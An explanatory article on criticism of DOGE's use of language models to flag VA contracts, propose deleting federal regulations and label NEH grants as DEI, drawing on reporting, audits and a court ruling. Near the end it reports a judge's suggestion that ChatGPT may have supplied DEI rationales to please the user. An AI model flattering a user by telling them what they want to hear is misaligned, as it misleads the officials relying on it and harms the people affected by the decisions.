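# Criticism of DOGE's use of AI in US government decisions

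## What DOGE was and which decisions it gave to language models

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was an effort by President Donald Trump's second administration to shrink the federal government. It began on January 20, 2025, and the billionaire Elon Musk led it in practice. Its staff looked for contracts, grants, regulations and jobs to cut. For part of that work they used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. AI governance researchers, civil-liberties groups and a federal judge have criticized how they used these models. Former government technologists have also criticized DOGE, though largely for other reasons.

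### Legal form and tasks

Trump created DOGE, which was never a department despite its name, through Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order renamed an existing White House unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. Within that unit, it set up the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization to pursue an 18-month agenda and close on July 4, 2026. The order also required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney.

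After the botched launch of the health insurance site Healthcare.gov, the Obama administration founded the Digital Service in 2014 to bring engineers and designers from private companies into government for a couple of years at a time. Their projects included the Social Security website, free COVID-19 tests and a free tax filing site, according to Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025).

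The executive order gave DOGE teams only an advisory role. Each agency head chose the team's members in consultation with the administrator of the US DOGE Service, and the team lead advised the agency head. The order expressly preserved the legal authority of agencies and their heads, so they kept the power to cancel contracts and withdraw rules. This matters for the disputes over AI because, if a DOGE employee made the real decision with a language model and the agency head merely signed it, practice had departed far from the order.

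Most of the actual tasks came in later orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three from February 2025 in its report *DOGE* (2026):

- Order 14210 directed agencies to prepare large-scale reductions in staff.
- Order 14219 directed them to review their regulations, together with their DOGE teams and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and to look for ones to rescind or modify.
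- Order 14222 directed them to review contracts and grants for termination or modification, in consultation with the DOGE team lead.

Order 14158 does not mention AI, and GAO's summary of the other three orders includes no instruction for agencies to use it. DOGE staff seem to have decided on their own to use language models to get through the work.

In November 2025 Reuters reported comments suggesting that DOGE no longer existed, and officials pushed back. The federal chief information officer then explained that DOGE was no longer a centralized entity and that its staff now worked inside agencies, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). GAO says the temporary organization terminated on July 4, 2026, as scheduled, but the order does not end the US DOGE Service, which housed it. The Service and people in the agencies could therefore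 continue some of the same work.

In December 2026, DOGE survives mainly as that Service, a technology office that still carries its name. The office had roughly 90 employees in April 2026. When FedScoop asked Chase Ausley, one of its directors, whether cutting staff and contracts was still part of the mission, Ausley said the office was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies." No outsider has a full count of the people who did the cutting. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel in the White House and its related offices up to January 2026, but ten agencies did not supply the information it requested.

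OMB has said that it will not produce a closing report on DOGE's savings or job cuts, according to *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (WTOP News, 2026). DOGE claimed savings of $215 billion, far short of its original goals, according to *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026).

### How a language model sorts documents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. The user's input is called the prompt. If the prompt is a contract followed by the question "Could the agency's own staff do this work? Answer yes or no, and give a reason in one sentence", the model writes a yes or a no with a reason, because that is the most plausible continuation.

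To sort thousands of documents with a language model, a programmer writes a short script. For each document, the script combines the text with a fixed question, sends both to the model and saves the answer in a spreadsheet row. Often the script also sends a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every document and shapes how the model behaves. When the script finishes, the programmer sorts the spreadsheet by answer to get a list.

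A keyword search for "diversity" also brings up grants about the diversity of beetles. A language model can usually tell these from grants about diversity among people, and it can recognize a subject that a document never names. It's also fast and cheap, and every document gets the same question.

Some limits come with the design, whichever model one uses:

- In a script like this the model has only the text that the script sends. It can't telephone the hospital that uses the equipment.
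- It takes each document alone, so it won't notice that two contracts depend on each other.
- If the prompt contains a vague term, such as "essential" or "wasteful", the model has to fill in the meaning from its training, and the person who wrote the prompt may never find out what meaning it used.
- The one-sentence reason is more generated text. It may be a good reason, but it isn't a record of how the model got to its answer.

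### The case for using one

The February order on spending gave agencies 30 days to finish reviewing their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer who built DOGE's contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that the VA had 90,000 contracts and that nobody could review them all by hand in that time. The department puts the number at 76,000. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said that, as far as the department knew, no one had ever done such a review, and called it a "commonsense precedent."

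That argument is serious because a large agency that has never gone through all its contracts together is very likely paying for some things it doesn't need, and it would keep paying for them if it left the contracts alone. Musk also had a broader reason for hurry. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told a cabinet meeting that interest on the national debt now exceeds defense spending.

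The second half of the case is that the model makes no decisions. Lavingia said he put the flagged contracts at the top of a list of contracts and gave it to VA employees. Kasperowicz told ProPublica that the department cancels or reduces a contract only after multiple reviews, including by contracting experts and senior staff. If so, a mistake by the model would take a reviewer a few minutes to handle and would not affect veterans.

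The claim about volume is weaker than it first looks, because people could have skimmed all 90,000 contracts. At ten minutes each, that takes 15,000 hours, or about 90 people working full time for a month, in a department with nearly 500,000 employees. They could not easily have read the contracts properly, which at two hours each would take over a thousand people for a month, all of whom would have to understand both procurement and hospitals. But a language model given a short prompt doesn't supply that understanding either. The administration also chose the deadline itself, and Lavingia thought the job was "not really possible" in 30 days, even with code.

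The outcome therefore depends mostly on the people who review the filter's results. Human review here means a check by someone with the information, time and authority to reject the model's output. The filter saves labor only to the extent that reviewers look less closely than they would have without it, and the less closely they look, the more the model's answer determines the decision.

### Four kinds of decision

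DOGE staff used language models, or reportedly did, on four kinds of decision. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Decision | Agency | Tool | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Department of Veterans Affairs | Lavingia's script, running on OpenAI models | March 2025 | Published code |
| Regulations | Department of Housing and Urban Development; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" | July 2025 (date of the slides) | Leaked slides |
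| Grants | National Endowment for the Humanities | ChatGPT | Spring 2025 | Sworn testimony |
| Personnel | Office of Personnel Management, among others | A language model that the reports did not identify | From February 2025 | Unnamed sources |

Published code is the strongest of these, because anyone can read the prompt and see what the model had to work with. It doesn't show what officials did with the list afterwards. Sworn testimony can, at least where the lawyers thought to ask. Slides are made by people who want to promote their tool, so they are better evidence of what DOGE planned than of what it achieved. Claims from unnamed sources may well be true, but outsiders can't check them, so the personnel uses deserve more caution than the rest.

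### The critics

In an early protest from inside DOGE, 21 employees who had joined the Digital Service before Trump's inauguration resigned together on February 25, 2025. "We will not lend our expertise to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions," they wrote. According to *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025), they were about a third of the 65 or so who were left after DOGE laid off about 40 of their colleagues earlier that month.

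The letter from the 21 employees who resigned describes interviews on the day after the inauguration with people in White House visitor badges who would not give their names and asked about political loyalty. *21 employees of department renamed DOGE resign* (Steakin, Faulders and Scott, 2025) reports that the letter also accuses DOGE of "firing technical experts, mishandling sensitive data, and breaking critical systems." Musk replied that the 21 were "Dem political holdovers who refused to return to the office" and that DOGE would have fired them anyway. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that protests would not deter the president, but neither reply addressed the complaint about data.

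That complaint is still hard to settle. GAO looked at six agencies but could not determine the full extent of DOGE's access to their systems or whether DOGE had followed security rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

Other former staff spoke mostly about lost expertise. Mikey Dickerson, the Digital Service's first administrator, told Nextgov/FCW that the government would rely more on contractors and lose the ability to hold them accountable, which would raise costs. According to Goldman, Itir Cole, who had worked on software for tracking deadly diseases, wrote that DOGE fired nearly all of her team on the day she resigned, leaving them no time to hand over their work. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the Digital Service and wants government to have more in-house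 technical skill, called DOGE's approach "very indiscriminate" in an interview with KFF Health News. In August 2025 Erie Meyer, another co-founder, pointed out that the administration was asking for better-designed public services after DOGE had fired top designers.

None of these objections is about AI. The 21 signatories resigned three weeks before Lavingia wrote the contract tool, so they could hardly have been protesting DOGE's best-documented uses of AI. The letter is not evidence that they were critics of language models, and a good defense of the models would not answer their objections.

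The objections to the AI itself come mainly from researchers who study how governments use it. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that he doubted off-the-shelf language models were reliable enough for work this complex. Most of these researchers do not oppose AI in government. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) argues that a different administration could use the same technology well. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) suggests that DOGE hurt its own cause by tying AI to job cuts, which may have made agency staff less willing to adopt it.

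Civil-liberties and transparency groups care more about secrecy and fair procedure. American Oversight, which sues and petitions for government records, charges in *Everything We Know About DOGE (And Why We Don't Know More)* that DOGE has dodged transparency laws. The administration says those laws don't cover DOGE's records, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. The complaint is about DOGE in general, but it matters particularly where a language model is involved, because someone who loses a grant can't contest the question a model answered about it without knowing what the question was. Outsiders have seen the VA prompts because Lavingia published his code, with Musk's permission, and because a source gave the code to ProPublica.

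## Hallucination and other errors: veterans' contracts and federal regulations

People often call any mistake by a language model a hallucination. More exactly, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although nothing in its input or in the world supports it. Many of the mistakes in DOGE's tools had one of three other causes:

- The model saw only part of the document, or an old version of it.
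- The prompt used a category too vague to apply, or contained instructions that clashed.
- The task called for knowledge that the model didn't have, such as whether a hospital employs anyone who can repair a scanner.

A newer model would probably hallucinate less, but fixing the other errors still requires someone to send it the whole document, decide what the categories mean and supply the missing knowledge.

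### How the contract tool worked

Sahil Lavingia started at the VA on March 17, 2025, more than halfway through the 30-day review period. He had run a small e-commerce company and had no experience in health care or government. He finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them.

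The script prompted an OpenAI model twice for each contract. The first prompt was for basic facts, such as the vendor, the work and the total value. The second was to determine whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times the script sent only the contract's first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, which contain little more than summary information.

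ProPublica published the prompts with comments from experts, who found this cut puzzling because OpenAI had models that could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia answered that he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract. That explains the limit, but the script could still have covered every page by sending a long contract in pieces and asking the same question about each.

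Whether a contract was "munchable" depended on how far its work was from patient care. In ProPublica's copy of the prompt, Level 0 is direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 is consultants whose work VA employees can't take over. Lavingia told the model not to mark either as munchable. Everything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, and so was any service that employees could "easily" provide. He also listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection to keep and 23 "soft services" to cut. Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica reporters, objects in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* that under these levels, only someone like a bedside nurse counts as directly involved in care.

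The prompt also corrected errors from earlier runs, all of them contracts that the model had failed to flag. Lavingia supposed that a DOGE colleague had found the script not "aggressive enough". Correcting only for missed contracts can be a reasonable way to tune a filter if careful people check every flag, since nobody looks again at the wasteful contracts it misses, but it's a bad way if the checks are hasty.

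### What it got wrong

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth about $35,000. ProPublica calls these values hallucinations but gives two causes for such errors. Sometimes the model took an irrelevant number from the page, which is a hallucination because nothing in the text made that number the contract's value. In other cases, the error came from the input: the script had sent an outdated version of the contract, and the model reported a figure that appeared there.

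The $34 million figure probably came from standard wording that many contracts share, because a model that made up amounts would be unlikely to produce the same one more than a thousand times.

Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department under Obama, objected that the model did not need to extract contract values, which are already in USASpending, a public database. Jaquith said DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". This error is the hardest to excuse by a lack of time or good models, because DOGE could have looked up the values without a model.

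Vague categories had more influence on which contracts the tool flagged. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care." This applied the criterion fairly but produced an absurd result, because a modern hospital can't work for long without an internet connection. The model also flagged many audits, although Lavingia had told it not to. One answer described the audit work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and then classed it as a soft service.

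Some of the instructions were contradictory or incomplete. Lavingia listed "healthcare technology management" among the services to cut and "maintenance of critical medical equipment" among those to spare, but in hospitals these are largely the same work. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, noticed an instruction to "distinguish between medical/clinical and psychosocial support" that didn't specify which to keep.

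Another large group of errors came from missing knowledge. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that VA staff could easily do the work. The law professor Cary Coglianese said that such a judgment requires understanding medical care, management and the available staff. He added that many of these services are cheaper to buy, and that bringing them in-house could draw people away from patients. Lavingia partly agreed, and pointed out that the VA had a hiring freeze. The model was also told to consider whether maintenance prices were reasonable, which Jaquith said "is hard for a human to figure out." It even flagged a core part of the VA's own procurement system, because the prompts didn't say which contracts the department depends on or which ones the law requires.

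In one case, the model returned "not found" for every basic fact about a contract but flagged it anyway, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services." The contract was for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which hospital employees use to move patients. The model presented its guess as an assumption, so this isn't quite a hallucination. Lavingia's criteria allowed the model to answer "N/A" for contract modifications, but not for contracts it had no information about.

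The short extracts also led the model to miss contracts it was meant to flag. Lavingia told it to flag anything related to diversity programs, but it found very few, probably because the first pages of a contract rarely mention such programs.

### Whether reviewers could have caught the errors

Lavingia doesn't defend the output, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that time and tools were short, that VA staff would vet the list, and that no contract ended "without human review." His complaint about tools is credible. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, a blog post that quotes his own account, describes a restricted government laptop on which he couldn't install Python, a standard programming language.

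Whether vetting could have worked depends on the kind of error. The table covers the case where reviewers saw the model's reasons as well as its answers.

| Error | Kind of fault | Could a reviewer see it in the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number taken as the contract's value | Hallucination | Yes, when a thousand rows have the same value |
| Value from an outdated contract | Wrong version of the document | Only by looking up the current value |
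| Ceiling lifts | No usable text | Yes, every field reads "not found" |
| Office internet service | Vague category | Yes, the reason mentions internet connectivity |
| Billing audits | Clashing instructions | Yes, the reason calls the work essential |
| Work that staff could "easily" do | Missing knowledge | No, it depends on local staffing |
| Procurement system | Missing knowledge | Only if the reviewer knows the system |
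| Diversity programs missed | Only the first pages read | No |

The most embarrassing errors are therefore among the easiest to catch. Eleven hundred contracts at $34 million each come to $37 billion, nearly half of the VA's contract obligations for fiscal year 2025, which were about $78 billion according to U.S. Medicine. Anyone who added up the contract values should have become suspicious. The claim that staff could do the work in-house is more dangerous because it looks plausible and only someone at the hospital can refute it.

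Little is known about who read Lavingia's list. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In ProPublica's report on a forum that members of Congress held in June 2025, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" that included the career experts responsible for each contract. Scott Amey, general counsel of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told the forum that the VA's secrecy left no reason to be confident that anyone had done that work.

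The best evidence about the reviews comes from a September 2026 report by the VA's inspector general. On February 21, 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions (a contract can comprise several) and had less than 11 hours to review them, get senior officials' approval and report back. That is about 38 seconds per action, though several offices shared the work. Some offices didn't finish, but VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway, according to a blog's summary of the findings, Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). The VA had said in March 2025 that its experts could stop any cancellation that would hurt veterans.

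This rushed review happened almost four weeks before Lavingia wrote his tool, so it doesn't show how anyone treated his list. But the demands for quick decisions continued until June, and the VA's acquisition centers lost an average of 15 percent of their contracting officials in 2025, so the review of his list was probably rushed too.

### What happened to the contracts

ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop better cancer treatments. Another paid Columbia University to analyze blood samples for a VA study, and others were for recruiting nurses and measuring the quality of their care. The prompt did not make clear how to treat the sequencer contract, because Lavingia had told the model to spare critical medical equipment but cut "research services".

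The VA was already canceling similar contracts before Lavingia arrived, so the fact that a contract was flagged and then canceled doesn't prove that the flag caused the cancellation. In late February 2025 Secretary Doug Collins announced hundreds of cancellations, which he said were for "PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) that the leaked list of more than 870 contracts included suicide prevention, radiology and disability exams. The VA paused some of the cancellations, and in early March it announced 585 (Department of Veterans Affairs, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*, 2025).

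The senators also asked the inspector general to examine the AI tool, including which of the contracts it identified had ended. Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) reports that Blumenthal said the VA should cut waste thoughtfully and not "use AI and identify keywords in the contract". The tool did not work by keywords, but his complaint about crude sorting is still valid. The inspector general's reported findings cover deadlines, lists and dollar figures, and they don't establish what the tool contributed.

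*VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the VA terminated 435 contracts out of 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general reviewed. The senators' staff had earlier counted 655 from federal databases. On either count, most of the 2,000 or more contracts that the tool flagged seem to have escaped termination. This supports Lavingia's claim that the list was only a starting point, but it doesn't show that anyone looked carefully at the contracts the VA did end.

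Heckman (2026) reports in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the VA's contracting officers generally followed the rules for ending contracts. But a termination can follow every rule and still be unwise, because federal contracts usually let the government end them whenever doing so is in its interest.

Lavingia also said that VA staff later corrected the contract values. They may have, but the department made large errors in other contract figures. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department first valued the contracts it had ended at $120.9 billion, when the true total was $1.1 billion. The department also told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the real value was $74 million. The inspector general attributed the inflated figures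 to a faulty dashboard and to officials who didn't know contracting terms.

### SweetREX and the plan to repeal half of all regulations

DOGE applied the same method to federal regulations with a tool called SweetREX, named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate and third-year economics student. The tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini models.

The Washington Post obtained slides about the tool dated July 1, 2025. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE staff wrote in the slides that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". They wanted agencies to finish their own lists by September 1 and half of all regulations eliminated by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. According to DOGE, the tool had already gone through 1,083 sections of the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and written "100% of deregulations"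 at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a phrase that could mean anything from choosing the rules to drafting the notices.

The case for such a tool is that old rules accumulate and take a long time to review by hand. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* says that the work would take 3.6 million hours for 100,000 regulations and that the tool would save 93 percent of the labor. In the slides, DOGE also estimated that halving the regulations would save $1.5 trillion a year in compliance costs, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. That figure does not account for any benefits of the rules.

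According to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025), the tool's main criterion was whether the law still required a rule. Suppose Congress tells HUD to keep subsidized apartments safe and leaves the details to the department, which then requires landlords to repair a broken heater within 24 hours. No statute mentions heaters or 24 hours, so the law doesn't require this rule. A model that made no mistakes would still put it on the delete list, even though Congress authorized it and tenants are better off with it.

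HUD staff told the Washington Post that the model had misread statutes. A false statement about what a law says is a hallucination. A lawyer can catch it only by reading the statute, and the model was supposed to save lawyers that work.

Records that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained and released in 2026 contain more of the criteria. DOGE told HUD staff to look for "potential overreach" and "unnecessary burdens", according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* also lists costs to private business and limits on innovation. An elected administration is entitled to make these political judgments, but a model has to guess how much burden is unnecessary.

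DOGE also used *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, as a reference for whether rules comply with the law. In that case, the Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the decision is vague about how Congress can delegate authority, and that a language model couldn't make reasoned judgments on that basis.

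AI can help with a more modest version of this task. McLaughlin and Scacchi describe the Pacific Legal Foundation's Nondelegation Project, which uses AI to find rules that may be illegal because they rest on very general or unrelated grants of authority. They too want fewer regulations, but the project produces legal questions to investigate, while SweetREX recommended "keep, delete, or partial delete" for each rule.

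### Why repeal needs notice, comment and reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules, an agency must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one. It normally has to publish its proposal, let the public comment, consider the comments and give reasons for its decision. Courts can strike down an arbitrary repeal. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the administration had not properly considered whether to keep requiring airbags.

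The procedure is slow partly because it collects knowledge that isn't in the text of a rule. For example, the heater rule might prevent fires because tenants without heat use their ovens, and HUD may learn this only from a fire department's comment.

DOGE also wanted SweetREX to sort the comments. FedScoop reports an estimate of 2.4 hours for more than 100,000 comments, against about 36 hours for human reviewers. The human figure can't be right, because it allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, and the former Labor Department employee said that even hurried reviews often took weeks. Both figures on the slide may be averages for a whole regulation, since the supporters' figure of 3.6 million hours for 100,000 regulations also works out at 36 hours each, and a 93 percent saving would leave about 2.5 hours.

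Software can safely group thousands of identical form letters, but its summary may omit the only comment containing a fact that nobody at the agency knew.

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that agencies may not base a rule on factors Congress didn't intend them to consider, and that if nobody can tell what influenced a model's recommendation, nobody can rule out an improper factor. This objection is serious but perhaps not fatal, because courts can't see into officials' minds either and mostly judge the reasons and the record that an agency presents. An agency that does its own analysis of a model's suggested repeal could probably defend the repeal.

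Their other point, about how staff reviewed the tool's output, is harder to answer. HUD staff had to treat its proposed eliminations as "the default case" and explain any disagreement in a spreadsheet. DOGE told HUD that its staff would stay in control "every step of the way", with lawyers reviewing the results. Staff did formally make the final decision, but a busy employee could accept a deletion without explanation and had to write a rationale to keep a rule. The VA's reviews worked in a similar way even before Lavingia's tool existed. Staff who wanted to keep a contract had to justify it in 255 characters or fewer. In both departments people chose that default, and a more accurate model would not have changed it.

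The White House responded to the first reports by saying it was exploring "all options" for cutting regulations, according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had used SweetREX, and its public inventory of AI systems doesn't list the tool.

There is no public count of the rules that agencies have repealed with the tool's help. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that neither those records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's recommendation. The number for HUD could be zero. The only figure for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the "100%" in DOGE's own slides.

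## Accountability and due process: humanities grants and federal employees

Outsiders still don't know who accepted the models' suggestions at the VA or HUD. They know much more about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Scholars sued over its canceled grants, and their lawyers questioned DOGE staff under oath.

Critics of such decisions complain about a lack of accountability, of due process and of reasons, which are different things:

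- **Accountability** means that an identifiable person with authority makes the decision, can give the reasons for it and answers for them.
- **Due process** is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, chiefly notice and a chance to respond, before the government takes away something that the law protects.
- **The duty to give reasons** comes from administrative law. When someone challenges an agency's decision in court, the agency has to defend it with the reasons it had at the time.

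Suppose an agency head reads a scholar's whole file, cancels the grant for a reason she can explain, and tells the scholar a week afterward. She is accountable for the decision, but the scholar had no chance to respond. If the scholar instead gets a hearing before an official who can't change the result, there is a procedure, but no one is accountable for the decision.

### How DOGE chose the grants

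In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. On May 7, 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that ending the grants was unlawful, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her account relies on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

In January 2025, Trump issued orders against federal funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for "gender ideology". As a first step, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants made since January 2021, without using AI, and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman at the time, testified that they did this to identify grants the agency might end.

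Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the NEH's leaders on March 12, 2025. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He sent it the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet, with the same prompt each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..."

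The words "at all" in the prompt made even the slightest connection enough for a yes. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The limit of 120 characters, about 20 words, left ChatGPT little room to give reasons. Fox and Cavanaugh also did not read the grant applications, so they had little to check the answers against.

Some of the answers were absurd:

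- One project was a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT summarized it fairly and added "#DEI" without naming any connection.
- Another grant was for restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York. ChatGPT answered yes because the project celebrated the culture of the Dutch colonial period.
- A library wanted to digitize flap books, which have paper parts that readers lift. ChatGPT answered that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald testified that the answer mischaracterized the grant.

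The answers describe the projects more or less correctly, so the main cause was a vague category rather than hallucination, as with many of the VA tool's errors.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff's ratings in lists with a column headed "DEI Rationale". According to McMahon, the government ended 1,057 grants only because this process had marked them as related to DEI. The figure includes grants that the staff had rated, so it doesn't show how many were listed because of ChatGPT alone.

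Most of the 1,057 grants would probably have ended whatever ChatGPT answered. The government also ended at least 340 others and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be on the "keep" list, so a yes from ChatGPT could still count against a grant. But ChatGPT's text seems to have mattered more for justifying the cuts than for choosing them.

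### Who made the decision

On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer that he "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that there was no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald objected the next day. He wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a project continue where the rationale for its grant made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation. Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

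DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. One version told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms. It claimed that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar who objected would have been arguing against the wrong reasons. Two of the scholars who sued had taken leave from their teaching jobs because, they say, the NEH required it.

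The court didn't get the real reasons at first either. The government produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none showed that it had used keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to produce more, and it turned over about 3,700 additional documents. She found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

Some evidence may be permanently lost. ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment*, a press release from the scholarly associations that sued, alleges that McDonald and DOGE staff discussed the cuts on the messaging app Signal, which they had set to delete their messages automatically.

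### The accountability objection

Critics argue that someone must take responsibility for the reasons behind a public decision, that ChatGPT's text became the reasons for ending the grants, and that nobody tested that text. If all three claims are true, scholars lost their grants for reasons that nobody responsible for the decision had thought through.

Hardly anyone disputes that a person must be responsible for the reasons behind a government decision. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court required agencies to offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The government accepted this principle in practice by arguing that McDonald had made the decision himself.

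It is less certain that ChatGPT's text was the actual reason for the cuts. The text filled the rationale column, which DOGE used to justify them. But McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", and the keyword searches show that Fox had formed his views before he opened ChatGPT. For many grants, the model probably supplied a reason for a cut that DOGE already wanted to make. That is still a failure of accountability, and arguably a worse one, because the written rationale hides why DOGE made the cut.

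Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McDonald read some of the rationales and saw that they didn't justify ending the grants. The errors were visible, as many were at the VA. This time an official caught them before the letters went out, but he had no power to stop the letters.

### The government's answers

The government mainly argued that McDonald made the decisions, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon rejected this because DOGE had overruled McDonald, he couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't, and he had conceded in an email that the decision was DOGE's. Emails from McDonald's staff also contradicted him. The NEH's chief information officer had told one grantee that DOGE canceled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

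The other answer was about ChatGPT. Fox called its output an "intermediary step", which suggests that a person made a judgment afterwards, but McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review. She also took the government to be suggesting that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. In the words she quotes from its brief, however, the government said only that Fox used the tool to bring out context and "inform DEI rationale".

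In McMahon's view, ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so its classifications were the government's own. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the government to lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot made up. Courts punish those lawyers even when they blame the chatbot.

This is surely right, because if a model's output didn't count as the government's act, an agency could escape any constitutional limit by having a model do the sorting. The same reasoning means that someone is legally responsible for what AI produces in government, despite the common worry that nobody will be. In this case, it took a lawsuit and a year to find out who was responsible.

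A reason can be unlawful even when a person takes responsibility for it. One canceled grant was for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about it, and called the project "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalized women's voices. McMahon held that the Constitution forbids this kind of reason.

She has less support for her suggestion that ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. She infers this from how poor the rationales were. It could be true, since language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but an undefined term and the words "at all" would explain the same answers. One could test her suggestion by sending the same descriptions with a neutral question and counting how many answers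 change.

### What the court decided and left open

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government ended grants because of the viewpoints it thought they expressed.
- **Equal protection.** It selected grants by race, sex, religion and similar traits.
- **Lack of authority.** The terminations were *ultra vires*, meaning done without legal authority. Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair. DOGE had only an advisory role, even under the president's own orders.

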